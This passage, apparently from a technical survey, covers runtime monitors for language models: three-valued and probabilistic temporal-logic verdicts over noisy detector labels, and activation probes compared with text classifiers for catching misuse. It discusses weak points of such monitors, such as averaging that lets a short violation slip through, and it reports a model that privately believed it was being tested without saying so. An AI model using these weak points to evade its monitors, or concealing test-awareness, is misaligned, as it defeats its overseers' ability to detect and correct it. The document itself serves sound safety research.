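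### Labels that can be unknown

With two thresholds instead of one, a proposition can be true above 0.8, false below 0.2 and unknown in between. The past-time recursion changes only slightly. O h is true if h or the previous value of O h is true, false if both are false, and unknown otherwise. If the highest score for a pose was 0.5 and the model then asks for payment, the verdict on B is unknown.

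*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) extends definitive verdicts in a similar way. Its monitor checks for continuations that satisfy the formula, violate it or leave it undefined. It can then report, for example, "unknown, but it will never be violated", which is more useful than a plain "unknown" because the software no longer needs to prepare for an alarm. Kallwies and colleagues' method of solving for missing labels goes further, but it needs trustworthy assumptions about how events relate.

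*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor for an observer who sees only part of what happens. The monitor returns true or false only if the observations are sufficient to decide the property, and otherwise gives no verdict. With a neural detector, a strict version of this monitor would never give a verdict on a rule like B, since any label could be wrong. To give verdicts, it needs a limit on errors. If a developer can justify assuming that at most two of any ten consecutive labels are wrong, three detections of p within ten tokens prove that at least one was real. The counting rule is then sound, but a burst of three false detections would violate the assumption.

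A developer also has to decide how certain a label must be before the monitor uses it. *From Actions to Understanding* uses conformal prediction to label an agent's internal representations at each step as successful or failing.

### Probabilities and degrees of belief

A monitor can keep a probability for each state of its automaton instead of tracking only one state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) does this for agents that learn from rewards, using an automaton to track their progress through a task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adds a way to calculate the expected reward when the state is uncertain.

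For B, the important quantity is bₜ, the probability that a pose has occurred by step t. If qₜ is the probability of a pose at step t alone, then

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + (1 − bₜ₋₁) qₜ

With pose probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7 at the first three steps, b₃ is 0.973. If there is no later evidence of a pose and the probability of a payment request at step 5 is 0.8, the probability of a violation at that step is about 0.78.

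This calculation treats the uncertainty at each token as independent. If the detector outputs a pose probability of 0.001 at every token of a harmless text, bₜ still reaches 63% after 1,000 tokens. The probabilities therefore need calibration over longer stretches of text, or the monitor has to update them once per sentence instead of once per token.

Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each true-or-false proposition with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r observations in favour of a proposition and s against it, the usual values are

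belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. The temporal operators combine evidence from successive steps using a method the user chooses. In one artificial example, a misclassification briefly lowers the belief that a vehicle's situation is safe. With two of the three methods, the rest of the run outweighs this drop, so "always safe" holds. With the third, the belief falls below the threshold of 0.8, and the monitor permanently refutes the property. All the tests used synthetic traces of 80 steps.

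The more forgiving methods suit a lasting condition, such as whether an obstacle is ahead. They are a poor fit for "the model never asks for payment", because a single real request breaks that rule. In a 500-token reply, a ten-token request would give 490 observations for the rule and ten against, and the belief that the model had obeyed would be 490/502, or 98%. Combining evidence over the tokens of one possible request is reasonable, but combining it over the whole reply, like averaging, lets the other tokens outweigh a short violation.

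### Do activations tell a monitor more than text?

The model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently capable reader of the same text could in principle reach the same conclusions. The practical questions are how much that reader would cost to run and whether existing readers are good enough. In the GAVEL experiments, GPT-4 found as much misuse by reading the text as the activation detectors did, but it raised more false alarms.

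The results from the two companies show that monitors reading activations are roughly as accurate as monitors reading text, and much cheaper. On the cyberattack tests of Kramár and colleagues, the weighted error rate was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reading the text, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending 8% of cases from the probe to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

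Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the safeguards. The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It shared fewer errors with the text classifiers than they shared with each other, so averaging the outputs of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. For a temporal monitor, this suggests confirming a detection from activations with a text classifier rather than a second probe, which may fail on the same sentences.

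*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports better results for activations. Its pooled probes mostly beat three language models that read the written reasoning and had AUROCs from 66% to 88%. But unlike the language models, which were general judges, the probes had been trained on labelled examples.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe trained on a model's activations with a language model fine-tuned to read its text. The monitored model had 2.6 billion parameters and solved logic puzzles. Both the probe and the text reader used the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 and the text reader did about as well, so much of the information was in the text. The monitored model's confidence in its own tokens was a weak way to extract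 that information, with an AUROC of only 0.515.

Activations could become more valuable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into monitoring activations.

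Some of that work translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody would have to choose the concepts in advance, which is an advantage over a fixed set of detectors. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

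Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production. In December 2026, Lindsey judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translations are also a poor source of token-by-token labels for a formula. The describing model starts as a copy of the monitored one, so describing a single token in 50 words would take more computation than writing the next 50 words of the reply.
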